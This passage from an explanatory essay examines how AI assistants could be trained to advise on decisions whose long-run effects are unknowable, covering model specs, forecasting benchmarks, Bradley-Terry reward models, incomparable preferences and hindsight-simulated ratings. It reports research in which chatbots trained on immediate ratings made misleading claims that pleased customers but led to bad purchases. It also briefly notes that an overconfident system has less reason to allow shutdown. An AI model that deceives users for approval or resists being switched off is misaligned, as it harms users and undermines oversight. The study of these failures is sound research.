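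OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now "take more consequential actions in the world" and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It organises the new version around five values, one of which is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes taking account of the *foreseeable* consequences of a model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

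Anthropic is more explicit about policies in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude usually can't check who is asking, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic also notes that copies of a model share weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. Anthropic wants Claude to consider how many people a harm would affect and whether anyone could reverse it.

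Considering everyone who asks a question can change which response looks reasonable. Suppose ten million people ask for the same piece of chemical information. Nearly all of them gain 0.01 units of benefit from the answer, but one in a million uses it to do 20,000 units of harm. The benefits total about 100,000 units and the harm 200,000, so refusing is better, even though almost every conversation would have gone well.

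This method handles differences between users, and when people can foresee a harm, it makes sense to consider how widespread and reversible it is. But imagining everyone who might ask about job offers doesn't show whether slower-growing cities are good for later generations. If the assistant refused to discuss job offers, ten million people would still take one job or another, and their choices would also have distant effects. Doing nothing is safer mainly when it keeps options open, as when the assistant leaves a file undeleted.

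### How far does better forecasting help?

AI systems have recently become much better at predicting events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the summer difference far too small to count as evidence that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that season.

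De Neufville (2026), who works with the company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a Preseen system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines. In late August, a bot led the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, concluded in July that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for some questions, and *The copier line* reports that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably did better than the price they saw.

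In summer 2026, a team of all 274 forecasting bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. This suggests that combining many systems, as Hedden and Raghavan consider for hiring, works only if someone chooses them well. It doesn't show that the bots all make the same mistakes, because weak bots probably explain much of the result.

These forecasts cover only a few months. The questions in the spring comparison were about events between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A bot that does well on them may also be good at predicting how a policy will change commuting times by next summer. That is valuable because it can let us foresee some effects we would otherwise miss. But nobody has scored forecasts of a policy's effects several generations later, and nobody has done so for mosquito nets either.

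A company could also run an experiment, recommending the nearer job to half its users at random and the farther job to the rest. With two million people in each group, the difference between the groups' averages would have a standard error of 0.01, so the experiment could detect a difference of a few hundredths. But slower growth in the cities, or a change in house prices, would affect both groups, so comparing them would largely miss this shared side effect, which is what the company most needs to know about. Card and Smith are also sceptical of learning social policies by trial and error. Trial and error works best when the environment is stable and success is easy to measure. They think medical trials are a favourable exception because people agree on the aim and the results usually carry over to other patients.

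Better forecasters and experiments could still reduce our ignorance about such effects over time, but they can't supply an answer where there is no fact. A forecasting contest needs questions that events will settle, and no event will settle whether the world would have been better in 2100 if the assistant had recommended the other job. The organisers could ask what will happen if the company adopts each policy, but they would have to cancel the questions about the policy it doesn't adopt.

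The question about 2100 has an answer only if there are facts about what would have happened. If the two histories contain different numbers of people, it may also depend on whether there is one correct critical level. More accurate forecasts can't settle either point.

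## What could count as the right answer when an AI is trained on such decisions?

A developer has to train the assistant to say something about the two job offers, whether or not there is a fact about which one leads to a better future. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second AI system, the *reward model*, learns to score answers in line with those choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

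### One number for each answer

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard formula, which comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability is a *logistic function* of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

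The formula treats each choice as a noisy sign of how good the answers are. Suppose A recommends the nearer job, B recommends the farther one, and 52 of 100 raters choose A. The best-fitting scores differ by only 0.08, so the reward model rates the two answers almost equally.

A reward model gives each answer a number, so it always ranks two answers or ties them. Decision theorists call the assumption that any two options can be compared this way *completeness*. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, point out that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory of utility the method relies on, questioned this assumption. When an expert can't choose between two options, researchers often attribute this to irrationality and discard the comparison.

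Using the formula doesn't require believing in completeness. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the formula doesn't imply that human values are literally a single quantity, and the score is only a stand-in for whatever the raters were responding to. But the developer trains the assistant to maximise that score, so it matters what information the score leaves out.

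### A small improvement

Philosophers have a test for telling a tie from a comparison with no definite answer. Wang (2025) calls it the small improvement test in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, and others call it sweetening. In the earlier example, the slightly better mosquito net would have broken a tie, but it didn't settle the comparison.

Suppose that raters split evenly between A and B. A+ is the same as A but also mentions a cheaper train ticket, and 73% of raters prefer it to A. If A and B are tied, 73% should also prefer A+ to B. If the comparison between A and B is indeterminate, raters may still split evenly between A+ and B.

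| Share of raters who prefer | If A and B are tied | If A and B have no definite order | What the best-fitting scores predict in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| A+ to A | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| A+ to B | 73% | 50% | 58% |

If the developer compares only A with B, the scores are the same in both cases. Adding the other comparisons doesn't solve the problem, because no three scores fit the indeterminate case. B would need the same score as both A and A+, whose scores differ by a full point. If raters compare each pair equally often, the best fit puts B about 0.3 above A and 0.3 below A+. The reward model then ranks B above A and A+ above B, although the raters had no preference in either pair.

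A developer who noticed the poor fit still wouldn't know what caused it. Half the raters might firmly believe that people should live near their families, and the other half that they should move to big cities. A cheaper train ticket wouldn't change anyone's mind, so the group's choices would match the percentages for the indeterminate case even though every rater had a complete ranking. Wang argues more generally that choices alone can't distinguish an indeterminate comparison from a tie or from uncertainty.

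Asking the same person twice might help, because someone who has to choose between options she can't rank may pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. But Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that such a person will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices. That could be dangerous because, in the models they build on, a system that is too certain of what someone wants and treats her as irrational has less reason to let her switch it off.

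### Reward models that don't rank everything

One remedy is to give raters more labels to choose from. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) adds a "tie" label, but raters might use it both for answers that are equally good and for answers they can't compare. Drago and colleagues let raters choose between "better", "worse", "equal" and "incomparable". Their reward model has a separate score for each objective, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. The "incomparable" label becomes more likely as one option's advantages are spread more unevenly over the objectives.

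With one choice of the model's constants, an option that is 2 points better on one objective and 2 points worse on the other has a 78% chance of being labeled "incomparable". If the advantage rises to 2.5 points, the chance is 83%. So, as the test requires, a small improvement doesn't produce a preference.

This approach has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that no reward model that uses the four labels sensibly can keep a mathematical property of the standard one called convexity. Without it, training can get stuck on scores that aren't the best fit. The developer also has to know in advance how many objectives there are. Wang adds that most people would need training to tell "incomparable" from "I'm not sure", which makes the label hard to use in large surveys.

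Wang suggests using several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If they all score the same answer highest, the system prefers it. If they disagree, the system treats the choice as hard, and slightly improving one answer usually won't make them agree. This set of models is similar to the credence set for mosquito nets. Wang presents the system as a concept and hasn't built it.

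There is some evidence that several rankings describe choices better than one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that seven language models made circular choices that no single scale could explain, however much random noise it allowed for. A mixture of rankings predicted their choices better. The questions covered city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas. This matters for training because developers also use language models as raters. But it doesn't show that the questions lack answers, since whether one atom has a longer half-life than another doesn't depend on what a language model chooses.

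### Rating advice after the outcome

Raters can also prefer the wrong answer because they don't know what it will lead to. A shopper who wants an 8K television will be pleased when a chatbot says one is in stock, but less pleased if the television that arrives isn't 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which, after each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether it meets the customer's needs. The rater sees this simulated outcome before judging the conversation, so false claims no longer earn a good rating by raising the customer's hopes.

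Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with 11,000 comparisons for each task. During training, a larger language model acted as both the rater and the simulator. A purchase that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

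In one shopping experiment, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings pleased its simulated customers almost perfectly, with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But their purchases scored −0.71 on average. With simulated hindsight, the average rating was only 0.41, but purchases scored +0.18. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two shopping chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
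|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first impressions barely distinguished a misleading chatbot from a much more useful one. This is good evidence that ratings improve when raters know more, at least for shopping. But the buyers learned only whether the product met their stated requirement.

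Liang and colleagues also prove that, with enough hindsight, ratings come arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees the whole future. The proof depends on discounting, which gives later years less weight. If each year counts for 99% of the year before, about 90% of the total weight still lies beyond the first ten years, but less than 1% lies beyond the first 500. If every year counts equally, the guarantee no longer holds. Related later work hasn't extended the period of hindsight. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train simulated users that rate an assistant after each turn. This cuts the computing needed for training by more than half, but the ratings cover only a single conversation.

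Simulating centuries might make the ratings less useful, though this is an inference from the earlier job example and nobody has tested it. In that example, the nearer job had a 50.04% chance of being better overall. If raters saw one complete simulated future for each job, they would prefer the nearer job in about 5,004 of 10,000 comparisons. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 50, which would hide the effect of the shorter commute. Averaging about four million pairs of simulated futures would reveal it, but only if the simulator had the right probabilities for effects such as slower-growing cities, and nobody knows those probabilities.

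### Reducing error when there is a hidden answer

The right target for training depends on what kind of value distant consequences have. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) make a similar connection for vagueness. For example, they link learning people's preferences to the view that vague words have sharp but unknown boundaries, and refusing to accept a system's design to the view that some values can't be compared. They think neither response is enough, and argue that developers should deliberate with the people a system affects. Nobody seems to have extended this to cluelessness, so we mostly have to infer what the different views of total value imply for training.

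If Stefánsson and other realists about counterfactuals are right, one job may well lead to a better future, and a rater who prefers the other is mistaken. Raters' judgments are then what Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls *evidence* about the right answer. It therefore makes sense to choose well-informed raters, check how often they agree and follow the majority. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

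But the raters of the job offers aren't independent in this way, since they all base their choice on the same fact, the shorter commute. They could all choose the nearer job and still have only a 50.04% chance of being right, and adding more raters wouldn't raise that chance.

### Calibrated expectations

On Hájek's view, the right answer is the one with the highest expected value, based on objective chances. Giving each answer a single score suits this view, because exact expected values rank all the options. But the standard scoring formula measures how reliably raters prefer one answer to another, not how much better it is. If 95% of raters prefer A to B, the scores differ by about 3, whether A corrects a spelling mistake or saves a life.

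Showing raters the outcomes doesn't correct this if they only choose which outcome is better. In Jackson's example of the doctor, suppose one of the risky drugs has a 60% chance of a cure instead of 50%. Raters who see one simulated outcome for it and one for the safe drug will prefer the risky drug 60% of the time, so the reward model will score it higher. Yet its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340, compared with 80 for the safe drug.

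A developer who accepts Hájek's view should therefore collect probabilities and values separately. The assistant's probabilities should be *calibrated*, meaning that events it considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The developer can check this only for the near future, as with the forecasting contests.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

If there is no fact about which job leads to a better future, a rater who can't choose isn't making a mistake. This changes how a developer should treat inconsistent raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Such filtering probably makes the data more accurate if there is a hidden right answer, but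 otherwise it may remove the people who saw that the question was open and keep those who were overconfident.

The developer could instead ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studied this for AI systems that rate other systems' output. Two raters may both think that "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable labels for a comment, yet seem to disagree when each has to choose one. In a test with five commercial language models, the AI rater selected by the usual method of checking against people performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

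For the job offers, both recommendations might be acceptable, while an answer that gets a salary wrong would not be. But the developer can't give all acceptable answers the same score, because A+, with its train ticket, is better than A. If A, A+ and B are all available, only A+ and B should count as acceptable, but A should count too if A+ isn't available. This is maximality applied to answers, so whether A is acceptable depends on what else the assistant could have said.

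The developer could accept every answer that scores within 1 point of the best available, which helps a little. But suppose A can be improved twice, by more than 1 point each time, and neither improvement settles whether A or B is better. The final version then scores more than 2 points above the original, so B can't be within 1 point of both, and a single score fails even with this margin.

The developer also has to decide what the assistant should do when several answers are acceptable. If they all earn the same reward, an accident of training could lead it to recommend the nearer job to nine people out of ten, and so many similar recommendations would have shared effects. One solution is to reward the assistant for how it handles the question, such as by stating the facts correctly, asking what matters to the person, and admitting that it doesn't know which job is better for later generations.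 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly proposes replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to an AI system's social role. Wang objects that such standards can also produce hard choices. For instance, an adviser's duty to give a clear recommendation can conflict with the duty to admit uncertainty.

Somebody therefore has to choose the standards. Coyne describes giving a representative group of raters the *authority* to choose, much as a legislature has, without assuming that there is a correct choice. Disagreement among the raters is then not a sign of error. Coyne also recommends that developers split ratings into parts and treat each part differently. A developer could check the salaries against the job offers, score predictions about the commute once people have started work, and leave only the question about later generations to a vote.
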